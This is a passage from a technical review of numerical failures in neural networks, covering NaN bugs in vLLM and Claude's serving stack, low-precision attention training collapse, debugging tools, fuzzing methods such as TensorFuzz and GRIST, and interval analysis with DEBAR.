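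vLLM's developers had already fixed a bug of this kind in a different type of model. vadiklyutiy (2026), in *[BUGFIX][Mamba][Qwen3.5] Zero freed SSM cache blocks on GPU*, explains that Qwen3.5 combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text. The Mamba layers store float32 numbers and the attention layers store 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but both take blocks from the same pool. When an attention layer gets a block that a Mamba layer has used, it reads pieces of float32 numbers as if they were complete smaller ones. About 3% of all 16-bit patterns are NaNs in float16, so some of the leftovers are likely to be NaNs. These NaNs spread to other requests that used the same block, and the model's accuracy gradually fell as the server ran.

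The fix, which vLLM adopted in March 2026, clears each attention block before use. Clearing took about 1% of the time of a step that processes prompts and 0.1% of a step that generates text. The fix also introduced a slow memory leak, which another developer found in June. For models without Mamba layers, the program kept adding block numbers to a list that it never emptied.

The other explanation for CVE-2026-7141 is ordinary rounding. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a vulnerability database entry last updated in October, lists the vulnerability as disputed and says the proposed patch did not fix it. It quotes a third party who attributes the different outputs to how vLLM groups requests into batches, which changes the kernels and the rounding. Users who need identical outputs can turn on a setting that makes results independent of the batch.

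The rounding explanation seems more likely for ordinary attention models. Their old and new data have the same format, so a leftover value is normally finite, and multiplying it by zero gives zero. It would be NaN only if an earlier request had produced a NaN. vadiklyutiy notes that this can happen in rare cases, but a rare event would hardly explain differences that Zyz3366 saw in all ten runs. The patch also failed, which counts against the NaN explanation. Repeating the original test with the batch-independent setting would help distinguish the two explanations, because rounding differences between batches should disappear while an effect of old memory should remain.

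Administrators have received conflicting advice. In June, the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141*, still recommended a patch and mentioned no dispute. OSV lists a severity of 2.9 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* lists 5.6 and warns that the flaw could expose information.

Even if rounding explains this report, uninitialised memory can still cause NaNs. elvircrn (2026) describes another case in which attention kernels skipped the padding in a batch and left the output memory for that padding uninitialised. A NaN in that memory could then reach real tokens in later operations.

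### Faults in libraries, compilers and chips

A developer who can't find a mistake in a program may have to look for one in the software or hardware it runs on. Zou, Zhai and colleagues tested the neural network libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and MindSpore in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025). Their tool, DLMMM, generates small networks and runs each one in all three libraries on the same input. It counts a bug if only one library returns NaN, or if one library's output differs from both of the others by more than 0.15. It found 175 bugs: 73 in TensorFlow, 60 in PyTorch and 42 in MindSpore.

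This figure probably overstates the number of library faults. Zou and colleagues attribute many of the bugs to random operations such as dropout, which sets some activations to zero. Two correct libraries can disagree after dropout because they drop different activations. Other differences came from accumulated rounding errors or different padding rules. Developers confirmed 16 of the 19 crashes that the tool also found, but Zou and colleagues report no confirmations for the 175 NaNs and inconsistencies. They tested versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch from 2022.

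Several faults can also produce the same symptom. ANEgpt, the earlier training system for Apple's Neural Engine, always produced NaNs at the second step when it resumed training from saved weights. Two of the causes were float16 overflow and outdated weights. *Orion* traced the third to code that could write meaningless values to weight files because the saved weights didn't have the layout it expected. The three bugs interacted, so a developer who fixed only one might still have seen a NaN at the second step and concluded that the fix was wrong. Orion trained for 1,000 steps without a NaN after all three repairs. However, one repair replaces any NaN in the gradients with zero, so the absence of NaNs is weak evidence on its own. The fall in loss from 12.3 to 6.2 in one run is more reassuring.

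Apple's chip made debugging harder because much of its behaviour is undocumented. *Orion* lists 20 restrictions, several of which cause wrong results without an error message. For example, the chip matches inputs to a program's variables in alphabetical order by name, not in the order the programmer gave them. Its built-in attention operation ignores the mask that stops tokens from using later ones. After about 119 compilations in one process, later ones can fail silently.

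Large companies have similar problems. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why its Claude models had given worse answers for several weeks. One cause was a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. The bug's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0.

The original problem was a mismatch in precision. Claude computed the probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to float32 to save time. Different operations could therefore give different results for which token was most likely. For example, a probability of 0.501 rounds to 0.5 in bfloat16. If one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.501 and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability, the second operation discards the most likely token because it uses the rounded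 value.

Anthropic added a workaround for a mismatch in Claude's code. In August 2025, it deployed new code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding. Claude's code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly. This method should have made mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but a compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, and only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

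This second bug was hard to study. According to Anthropic, its behavior changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Engineers confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where they removed the new code as a precaution. Two unrelated bugs were degrading answers at the same time, so user reports didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

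None of this produced a NaN to look for. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The company switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and moved some operations to float32, accepting a small loss of speed.

### Tracing a failure in low-precision attention

For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reported that the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. This happened when they used bfloat16 with flash attention, a method that saves memory by computing attention in blocks. They knew that switching to float32 or standard attention avoided the problem, but they didn't know why. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced the problem to the rounding of individual sums.

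They began by making the failure repeatable. They recorded the exact sequence of training batches from a run that failed and used it in every later experiment. Then they changed one thing at a time:

1. They made flash attention process the whole sequence as one block. Training still failed, so the division into blocks wasn't the cause.
2. They measured the weights in each layer and found abnormal growth in the attention weights of layer 2. Using flash attention only in that layer was enough to cause the failure. Using standard attention only in that layer prevented it.
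3. They examined a number δ that flash attention computes for each token in the backward pass. It is the sum of the attention outputs O multiplied by their gradients. A mathematically equivalent formula that doesn't use O prevented the failure.
4. They computed O in float32 and left everything else in bfloat16. This also prevented the failure, so the rounding error had to be in O.
5. They found unusually large weights in 6 of the layer's 12 attention heads. Computing O in float32 for those six was enough.

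This located the error but didn't explain why it was so harmful. Rounding errors normally go in both directions and largely cancel out. Here, the error in δ was consistently positive over the 100 steps they examined. It also changed the weights in a similar way for different tokens and at different steps. If R is this shared pattern of change and α is a constant, the error in the gradient is roughly

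α × (sum of the errors in δ) × R

The errors therefore pushed the weights in the same direction again and again until training collapsed.

To find out why the errors had the same sign, Qiu and Yao looked at how attention computes O. After softmax subtracts the largest score, the token with that score gets exp(0) = 1. If two tokens tie for the largest score, both get exactly 1, and the program adds their values without scaling them down first. In the features that caused the trouble, most of those values were negative.

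Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4 in magnitude, and 1/32 apart between 4 and 8. So when two values between −2 and −4 are added, about half of the possible sums lie exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers. The standard rule rounds such ties up about as often as down, but the total also includes small negative contributions from other tokens. These push it just past the halfway point, so it always rounds to the more negative number.

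In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact total is about −4.7040. The two nearest bfloat16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875. The total is just past their halfway point, −4.703125, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the main sum isn't at a halfway point, rounding removes only the small contributions, which causes a positive but much smaller error, so the negative errors dominate. The gradients of O were also negative in these features, and a negative error times a negative gradient makes δ too large.

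As a final test, they changed the number that softmax subtracts from all the scores when there is a tie, so that the tied tokens get exponentials below 1. GPT-2 then trained for 600,000 steps and a larger version for 100,000, both without an explosion.

The diagnosis is convincing because Qiu and Yao could start or stop the failure by changing a single layer, and later changes to smaller parts of the calculation supported the same conclusion. Their results were consistent across two Nvidia processors and one from Huawei, so a faulty chip is an unlikely cause. But they studied one failure in an old, small model, and they say their fix may not help with other kinds of instability. A search for NaNs would not have found the cause, because the rounding errors that started the failure were all finite.

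### Debugging tools and their costs

The simplest tool checks that every value is finite after each layer. It finds the first layer that returns a NaN or infinity, provided that the failure recurs and no operation inside the layer replaces the bad value with a finite one. The program has to read every value again, and on a graphics processor it also has to wait for the result of the check before it can stop.

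PyTorch's anomaly detection checks for NaNs in the backward pass. It records where in the program each operation ran, and if the gradient of an operation becomes NaN, it stops the program and reports that line. In the batch normalisation example, it would point to the square root at step 1,001 instead of letting the loss become NaN at step 1,002. It doesn't check the forward pass, so it can't help with inference. PyTorch recommends it only for debugging because it slows the program down.

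JAX, Google's numerical computing library, has a setting that checks the results of compiled functions for NaNs. When it finds one, it runs the function again one operation at a time, without compiling it as a whole, to identify the operation responsible. This second run can be much slower. It may also produce no NaN if the compiler's optimisations caused the original one, as in the fused multiply-add example.

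Other tools work inside the kernels on a graphics processor. *FPChecker* (2019) adds checks when the program is compiled and reports the line of code where an exception occurred. It needs the program's source code, and it made programs 1.5 times slower on average. *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* (2023), by Li, Laguna and colleagues, presents a tool that adds checks to the machine code instead, so it can examine libraries whose source code isn't available. One part of the tool reports where exceptions occur, and another shows how they move through the instructions. In 115 programs, GPU-FPX found 22 exceptions that the programs didn't handle. According to its code page, it is 16 times faster than BinFPE, an earlier tool of the same kind.

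Training monitors check for broader signs of trouble, such as a growing loss or weights that hardly change. Ben Braiek and Khomh built one called TheDeepChecker and compared it with Amazon's SageMaker Debugger.

| Tool | What it can locate | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *FPChecker* | line of source code in a kernel | 1.5 times slower on average |
| *GPU-FPX* | machine instruction, and how the NaN spreads | 16 times faster than BinFPE |
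| TheDeepChecker | symptoms in training, checked every 10 steps by default | about 10 times slower per monitored step |
| SageMaker Debugger | symptoms in data saved about every 500 steps | at most 13% slower per step |

SageMaker Debugger adds less overhead partly because it saves data rarely, so a NaN may be hundreds of steps old by the time the tool examines it. TheDeepChecker is meant for short test runs, so its slowdown matters less, but a short run is less likely to include a rare failure.

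Ben Braiek and Khomh asked two engineers, each with three years of TensorFlow experience, to repair ten faulty programs from Stack Overflow using only TheDeepChecker's messages. The engineers found the main fault in most of the programs. Both engineers failed on two programs whose users had reported a NaN loss, which came from multiplying zero by the logarithm of zero. In one, they replaced a sum in the loss with an average. In the other, they stopped the program from passing logits to a loss that expected probabilities. Both changes were reasonable, but neither removed the logarithm of zero.

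The tool treats a NaN loss as a diverging loss, so its messages didn't point the engineers to the logarithm. The NaN also occurred infrequently, and a monitor can only report values that occur while it is running. Ben Braiek and Khomh conclude that fuzzing, which deliberately generates unusual inputs, is better suited to finding such bugs.

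## How can triggering inputs be found by search?

A search program runs a network on one input after another and uses each result to choose the next. This can uncover failures that random testing almost never hits. Some of the main methods keep inputs that make the network do something new, while others look for inputs that push an operation closer to a value it can't handle.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

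Fuzzing runs a program on many randomly altered inputs to see if any break it. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the altered inputs that make the program do something new, then alters those further. For ordinary software, "something new" usually means running code that no earlier input reached. If one random change gets an input past a program's first check, the fuzzer keeps that input, and the next change might get it past the second.

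Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. A layer does the same matrix multiplication whatever numbers it receives. The code contains branches, but many depend on the size of the matrix, which stays the same. One ordinary image may reach almost all the code that any image can, in which case a fuzzer guided by coverage would discard mutations of that image for reaching no new code.

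Researchers had already proposed other measures, such as the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. But 25 random MNIST images are enough to activate nearly every neuron in a digit classifier, so this measure soon stops giving guidance.

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, compared whole lists of activations instead. Their tool, also called TensorFuzz, counts an input as new if its activations are far from all those recorded so far. It works as follows:

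1. **Start a corpus.** The corpus is a collection of valid inputs, such as a few images of digits.
2. **Choose an input.** TensorFuzz favours recent additions. An input's weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each unit of time since it joined the corpus. If one input joins per unit of time, the newest has a 63% chance of selection and the one before it 23%.
3. **Mutate it.** For an image, TensorFuzz adds random noise and clips the pixels to their normal range. The user can also limit how far any pixel moves from its original value. For text, TensorFuzz deletes, adds or replaces a random character.
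4. **Run the network.** TensorFuzz records some of the activations. The logits, or the layer before them, are often enough.
5. **Check for a failure.** If a value is NaN or infinite, TensorFuzz saves the input as a test case.
6. **Check for new coverage.** TensorFuzz finds the nearest recorded list of activations and measures the distance to it. If the distance exceeds a threshold L, the input joins the corpus. The process then returns to step 2.

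Suppose L is 1 and the corpus contains one image, with logits 2, −1 and 0. A mutated image with logits 2.3, −1.2 and 0.1 is 0.37 away, so TensorFuzz discards it. An image with logits 4, −3 and 0 is 2.83 away, so TensorFuzz keeps it and may mutate it again.

This probably helps to find numerical failures because ordinary logits soon fill the corpus. After that, an input has to produce unusual logits to count as new, and very large logits break a badly written softmax. The threshold needs some tuning because if it is too low, almost every mutation counts as new and the search is unguided.

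### The MNIST experiments

To test TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a cross-entropy loss they had deliberately written badly. After 35,000 training steps, the classifier had a validation accuracy of 98%, and no image in MNIST caused a numerical error. They then ran the fuzzer ten times from random starting images, and it found a non-finite value every time. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

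The experiment shows that fuzzing can trigger a failure that a whole data set and a million random samples did not trigger. It can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers planted this one. They also put it in the loss, which a deployed classifier doesn't normally compute.

A planted defect can also favour one search method over another. Extreme logits trigger this one, which suits a fuzzer that collects unusual activations. Other failures would be much harder for TensorFuzz to find. For example, it would probably miss the division by zero that occurs when a camera's lens cap is on, because adding random noise to a photograph will practically never make every pixel equal.

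It is also unclear how much of TensorFuzz's success came from its coverage measure. TensorFuzz can build up many small changes to an image, so if the random search changed each image only once, a fuzzer that kept inputs at random might also have beaten that search.

In *TensorFuzz*, Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) found broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories, as well as planted defects. They also combined the fuzzer with property-based testing, in which a developer states a property that the output should always have, such as containing no NaN, and a program looks for inputs that violate it.

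In the 2018 study, Odena and Goodfellow also looked for silent errors. They trained a digit classifier in float32, this time without a planted defect, and made a copy with its weights and activations truncated to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then mutated test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.4. For about 70% of the images tried, it found a mutated version that the two classifiers labeled differently. Random search with the same number of mutations found none.

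The experiment shows that two versions of a network can agree on 10,000 images and still behave differently on similar ones. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the fuzzer probably found images on which two classes were nearly tied, so rounding decided the answer and neither version was clearly wrong. A change of 0.4 is also large if the pixels ran from 0 to 1.

### Measuring the distance to a NaN

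A gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise or lower some number, so following it should be much faster than adding random noise. But the search needs a number that measures how close the network is to producing a NaN, and Odena and Goodfellow saw no straightforward way to define one. NaN is not on the number line, so an output of 500 is no closer to it than an output of 5.

Yan and colleagues solved this problem by looking at what goes into an operation instead of what comes out. A logarithm fails when its operand reaches zero, and an operand of 0.05 is clearly closer to zero than one of 0.2. Their tool, GRIST, calculates a *suspect loss* f, which shrinks as the operand x approaches the edge c of its invalid range:

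- If the operation needs x > c, then f = x − c.
- If the operation needs x < c, then f = c − x.

For log(x), f is simply x. For exp(x) in float32, GRIST uses 88 − x. If an operation is valid between two limits, GRIST uses the nearer one. It then updates the input to reduce f:

new input = clip(input − ε × sign(gradient of f))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0, so every pixel that affects the operand moves by the same amount, ε. Yan and colleagues set ε to 0.15. The clip function keeps each pixel in its legal range.

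Suppose a program takes two pixel values between 0 and 1 and computes log(d), where d = 0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.1. The suspect loss is d, with gradient (0.6, −0.4), so each update lowers x₁ by 0.15 and raises x₂ by 0.15.

| Update | x₁ | x₂ | d | log(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.10 | NaN |

Using only the gradient's sign keeps every step full-sized unless the gradient is exactly zero. This helps when the gradient is tiny. In a softmax, a probability close to zero has a gradient close to zero, so steps proportional to the gradient would hardly change the image.

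GRIST also changes random numbers that a program draws only once, such as initial weights. It treats the operand as a linear function of the random number and sets that number to the value that would make the operand invalid. One program in the study divides by a "gain" drawn at random between 0 and 16. The divisor is the gain itself, so the gradient is 1, and GRIST sets the gain to zero for the next run.

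Training programs normally load new examples at every step, which would discard the altered ones. GRIST keeps most of them and replaces the 5% that seem least useful with fresh examples, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Without the replacements, GRIST found only 67 of the 79 bugs in its benchmark and missed six that the programs' own data had triggered.

Because GRIST alters examples while the program trains, the weights may change too. An input it finds therefore shows that the training program can fail, but not necessarily that the finished model can. To test a finished model, a developer could freeze the weights and update only the input.

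GRIST's list of risky operations doesn't include additions or matrix products, so GRIST doesn't search for overflow in float16 activations. But this overflow has a simple suspect loss, 65,504 − |a|, where a is the activation. In the three-layer network at the start, a = 100x₁ + 100x₂, so from a positive input such as (2, 1), each update would raise both inputs until their sum passed about 655.

### How well GRIST works

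GRIST triggered 78 of the 79 bugs within 30 minutes each. It missed one bug in an exponential, whose operand came very close to the limit without crossing it. When given an hour, GRIST triggered that bug too, after 58 minutes on average.

The score of 78 out of 79 is biased in GRIST's favour, because Yan and colleagues included 56 new bugs that either GRIST or DEBAR, a tool that analyses programs without running them, had found. Only the other 23 bugs, which were already known, provide an independent test, and GRIST found 22 of them. When the study came out, developers had confirmed eight of the new bugs and fixed three.

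Yan and colleagues also report that running the programs on their own data took 8.79 times as long as using GRIST. This probably understates the benefit, because they counted only 30 minutes for each of the 34 bugs that the ordinary runs never triggered. For the other 45, their figures give an average of 32 seconds with GRIST and 556 seconds without it, or 17 times as long.

GRIST's speed depends on having a gradient to follow. ReLU's slope is zero for negative values, so if every path from the input to the risky operation goes through a ReLU that is returning zero, the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the input. TensorFuzz doesn't use gradients, so it can continue in such cases.

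Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a way around this in *NNSmith*, while trying to avoid NaNs rather than trigger them. NNSmith tests the compilers that turn networks into fast programs by generating random networks and checking whether the compiled version gives the same output as the original. A NaN makes this comparison useless, and 56.8% of the generated networks with 20 operations produced a NaN or an infinity when run with random weights and inputs.

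NNSmith uses gradients to search for weights and inputs that don't produce non-finite values. It finds the first operation that returns a non-finite value, measures how far its operand is inside the invalid range, and changes the weights and inputs to move the operand out of that range. Where a ReLU has a slope of zero, NNSmith substitutes a small positive slope so that the search can continue. It found usable weights and inputs for 98% of the networks. The same substitution could help a tool like GRIST search for inputs that produce a NaN.

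### Soft assertions

GRIST can only target operations whose invalid ranges someone has written down. To cover other functions, Sharmin and colleagues trained small models to learn where those functions fail. They call these models *soft assertions*. A soft assertion takes the values that are about to enter a function and returns one of three signals:

- **Increase:** larger values should trigger an error.
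- **Decrease:** smaller values should trigger an error.
- **No change:** these values should already trigger an error.

To create the training data, a program runs the function in isolation on many inputs. If 10 triggers an error and 30 doesn't, the program labels 10 "no change" and 30 "decrease".

The program also has to detect errors that don't produce a NaN. Sharmin and colleagues used six kinds of check, including comparing different libraries and repeating a calculation with more bits. For example, the remainder when 1,933,053,808 is divided by 53 is 19, but float32 gives 35 because it can't store that number and rounds it up by 16. Repeating the calculation in 64 bits reveals the mistake.

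Sharmin and colleagues trained soft assertions for only 25 of the 61 unstable functions in their database. Each soft assertion is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on about 40,000 examples. The forests weren't very accurate, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.61 and 0.67 depending on input size. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33.

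The fuzzer runs an application until it reaches an unstable function, then gets a signal from that function's soft assertion. If the signal is "increase" or "decrease", the fuzzer uses the gradient to work out how to change the application's input:

change in input = direction × rate / gradient

Here the direction is 1 or −1, and the rate is a setting that controls the size of the change. The fuzzer also remembers earlier signals, so if the signal was "increase" at 10 and "decrease" at 100, it next tries a value between them. If the signal is "no change", the fuzzer finishes running the function and checks the result. A wrong signal therefore wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false report, which helps explain why such inaccurate models are still useful.

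Sharmin and colleagues compared their fuzzer with five other tools, giving each 30 minutes per program. RANUM, from Li and colleagues, combines search with mathematical analysis. Atheris is Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, and PyFuzz and Hypothesis generate inputs at random.

| Tool | Bugs found in GRIST's benchmark (of 79) | Bugs found in 15 GitHub applications |
|---|---|---|
| Soft assertion fuzzer | 79 | 13 |
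| RANUM | 79 | 3 |
| GRIST | 78 | 3 |
| Atheris | 25 | 3 |
| PyFuzz | 24 | 3 |
| Hypothesis | 23 | 3 |

Atheris, which uses code coverage to guide its search, did hardly better than the two random tools, as expected if nearly every input runs the same code. The three tools that use gradients found almost everything in the benchmark, so it can no longer be used to rank them.

The 15 applications are a better test because their bugs weren't known in advance. The other five tools together found only 6 of the 13 bugs. One reason is that soft assertions cover functions missing from GRIST's list, such as matrix multiplication. The soft assertion fuzzer can also catch wrong answers, and four of the 13 bugs produced a wrong result or an error message instead of a NaN or infinity. But developers had confirmed only one of the 13, and nobody knows how many bugs all six tools missed.

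### Keeping the inputs realistic

GRIST doesn't limit how much an image can change in total, so the final image may look nothing like the original. A developer might reasonably ignore a failure that only meaningless noise can trigger. The failures a search finds are more convincing if it allows only changes that could happen in real use.

Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, searched for triggering inputs in networks that process encrypted data without decrypting it. The encryption method, CKKS, supports few operations beyond addition and multiplication, so designers replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials. Each polynomial is accurate only within a certain range, which designers usually estimate from sample data. Outside that range, the polynomial's value grows rapidly and can ruin the whole output.

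Kern and colleagues used gradients to push activations away from the middle of their expected ranges. They allowed only small rotations, shifts and noise, so that the images still looked normal.

| Network | Test images | Out of range without changes | Out of range after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | USPS | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| Photographs, smaller network | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 0.10% |
| Photographs, larger network | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 46.70% |

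The larger photograph network did not fail on any image in the unchanged test set, but it failed on almost half of them after a rotation of at most 17 degrees and faint noise. The digit network failed on 5% of unchanged images because they came from a different collection from the one used to set the ranges.

These rates don't apply to float16. The designers set the ranges from sample data, so normal activations can lie close to their limits, whereas float16's limit is the same for every network and many networks stay far below it. The results are more relevant to 8-bit formats whose scale a developer fixes in advance from sample data.

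### What each method can and can't find

| Method | Guidance | Requirements | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | none | a way to run the network | most rare failures |
| TensorFuzz | distance from earlier activations | access to activations | inputs that random changes rarely produce |
| GRIST | distance from an invalid range | program code, gradients and known ranges | silent errors, unlisted operations and cases with zero gradient |
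| Soft assertion fuzzer | learned direction | program code, gradients, and a trained model and a check for each function | errors in functions without a soft assertion |

Each method produces an actual input, so a developer can reproduce the failure by running the program on it. The developer still has to decide whether that input could occur in practice.

None of the methods can guarantee that a network is safe if the search finds nothing. The rule of three doesn't apply, because it needs a random sample of real inputs and a search is designed to pick unusual ones. For the same reason, a successful search can't show how often users will encounter the failure.

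### Searching large language models

Most of the programs in these studies are small. Language models are harder to search because their inputs are tokens, which can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The search has to replace whole tokens and test the result. It can still use gradients to choose which replacements to try, as in Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to find prompts on which the same model behaves differently in bfloat16 and float16. Random search and an ordinary fuzzer rarely found such prompts.

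A search program could look for inputs that cause float16 overflow by trying to increase the model's largest activation. Chen and colleagues measured activations with PyTorch hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen layer produces its output. The program could use the same hooks on a bfloat16 version of the model, replace a few tokens at a time and keep the changes that increase the largest activation.

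The choice of starting texts also affects the search. *GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference* (2026) reports that GPT-2, running entirely in float16, had a NaN rate of 0.3% on random inputs and 1.8% on Wikipedia text. The real text produced more extreme attention scores, which made softmax more likely to overflow. A fuzzer that starts from random tokens may therefore begin further from a failure than one that starts from ordinary sentences. Running softmax in float32, as standard language-model software already does, removed all the NaNs.

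Some researchers have tested strange inputs without a guided search. *Sable* (2026), a method for proving that a language model's output was computed correctly, uses integer arithmetic that works only if certain values stay within fixed limits. Its evaluation found no values outside those limits in three Qwen models, either on 3.45 million tokens of real text or on 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, such as one token repeated 4,096 times, random digits and random bytes.

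This is encouraging, but the real text was only 3,464 sequences. Even if they were independent, the failure rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. The test also covered only the models' processing of prompts, not their generation of text.

For the two Qwen3 models, the test tried all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary as the first token. Their activations at the first position depend only on that token, so no prompt can push them out of range there. This is useful because massive activations often occur at the first token. The result applies to *Sable*'s integer arithmetic, but a developer could test for float16 overflow the same way with 151,936 very short runs.

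### AI agents that look for numerical bugs

Language models can also look for numerical bugs in other programs. The simplest approach is to give a model code and ask whether it contains an error. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) found that this works better for obvious errors than subtle ones. The average F1 score was 0.83 for division by zero, 0.65 for underflow and 0.62 for cancellation, which is the loss of digits when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

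The models also tended to miss overflows in the middle of a calculation when the final result was an ordinary number, as in the earlier example of x/(x² + 1). They reasoned about the start and end but overlooked the values in between. Larger models, newer models and models trained to reason step by step did better on the subtle errors.

An agent can look for failing inputs by running code as well as reading it. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads a Python package's code and documentation, infers what properties its functions should have, and writes tests for them. The Hypothesis library then generates the test inputs. If a test fails, the agent checks whether the package or the test is at fault before writing a report.

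The agent tested 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at an average cost of $5.56 each. One described a bug in NumPy's function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers should never be negative, but cancellation sometimes made them so. A program that took the logarithm of a negative result would get a NaN. NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

Many of the agent's bug reports were wrong. Maaz and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth and checked 50 of the rest, chosen at random. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% worth reporting to developers. Of the 21 highest-scoring reports, 18 were real bugs. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

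The agent's main advantage is that it can decide what to test. Sharmin and colleagues ran Hypothesis with default settings on GRIST's benchmark, and it found only 23 of the 79 bugs. Hypothesis found a bug in NumPy because the agent had given it a specific property to check. An agent could likewise read a trained network's code and suggest cases that random noise would hardly ever produce, such as a blank image, a fully masked sequence or an empty average.

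Researchers are also using language models to look for errors that produce no NaN. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this search in the libraries on which neural networks run.

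## Can a network be shown to be free of numerical failures?

A program can sometimes prove in seconds that no input within stated limits will make a given operation fail, which searching for failing inputs can't guarantee. The proof holds only under assumptions about the inputs, the weights and the arithmetic, any of which a deployed network can violate.

### Interval analysis

Interval analysis runs a network on ranges instead of single numbers. The developer gives every input and weight a lower and an upper limit, and the analysis calculates the limits of each later value. The rules for addition and subtraction are

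[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

To multiply the ranges [a, b] and [c, d], the analysis uses the smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc and bd as the bounds of the result. If an operand's range overlaps the operation's invalid range, the analysis reports a possible defect.

Li and colleagues work through a classifier with two inputs and two classes. Its loss takes the logarithm of each probability p and of 1 − p. They assume every input, weight and bias (a constant added to each logit) lies between −10 and 10.

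| Value | Range |
|---|---|
| One input times one weight | −100 to 100 |
| Sum of two such products | −200 to 200 |
| Logit, after adding the bias | −210 to 210 |
| Probability p, from softmax in float32 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 − p | 0 to 1 |

The smallest probability, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸³, occurs when one logit is −210 and the other is 210. Float32 stores it as zero. The other probability rounds to 1, so 1 − p is zero for that class. Either logarithm can therefore have an input of zero, and the analysis flags both.

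If the analysis doesn't flag an operation, no combination of inputs and weights within the limits can make it fail, as long as the calculated ranges allow for rounding. No test set could guarantee this. However, the guarantee doesn't cover values outside the limits. Li and colleagues' limits for ResNet-50's weights, for example, reflect the values typical of well-trained models, but training doesn't enforce them. A developer with a finished model can use its actual weights instead of assumed limits.

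### False alarms

Interval analysis doesn't track whether two values depend on the same variable. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives a range from −1 to 1.

*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with code adapted from an object detection program. The code builds a rectangle from a centre c and an offset o, with its left edge at c − o and its right edge at c + o. It sets the top and bottom edges the same way, then computes 1 divided by the area. Suppose c lies between −1 and 1, and o between 1 and 2.

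| Value | Range from interval analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Left edge | −3 to 0 | −3 to 0 |
| Right edge | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Width | 0 to 6 | 2 to 4 |
| Area | 0 to 36 | 4 to 16 |

The analysis reports a possible division by zero that can't happen. (Zhang and colleagues give −18 as the area's lower limit, but the false alarm is the same.) Zhang and colleagues' tool, DEBAR, avoids this false alarm by storing linear formulas as well as ranges. It calculates the width as (c + o) − (c − o) = 2o, so the centre cancels out and the width is between 2 and 4.

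Normalisation causes the same problem in networks. In the three-layer network at the start, suppose both inputs lie between 1 and 10. Layer 2 produces one value between 100 and 1,009 and another between −1,000 and −91. Their mean lies between −450 and 459, so interval analysis puts the first value minus the mean between −359 and 1,459. This range includes zero, as does the corresponding range for the second value, so the analysis warns that the standard deviation could be zero. But the standard deviation is always half of a, which is at least 100. If the inputs can be as low as 0, however, the warning is correct, because the input (0, 0) makes both values zero and the normalisation computes 0/0.

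An alarm can also be correct even if the failure could not occur in exact arithmetic. Some programs compute a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, then take its square root. The exact difference is never negative, but when the values are nearly equal, rounding can make the computed difference slightly negative, and its square root is then NaN.

### DEBAR's results

DEBAR starts with one range per array and splits it only when different parts of the array go through different operations. Storing a separate range for every number is more precise but slow, and this approach ran out of time on 33 architectures with a limit of 30 minutes each. An analysis that never split the range would be fast, but too crude for the rectangle program. The code there puts all four edges into one array, so they would share the range −3 to 3, and the analysis would raise an alarm whatever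 the offsets were.

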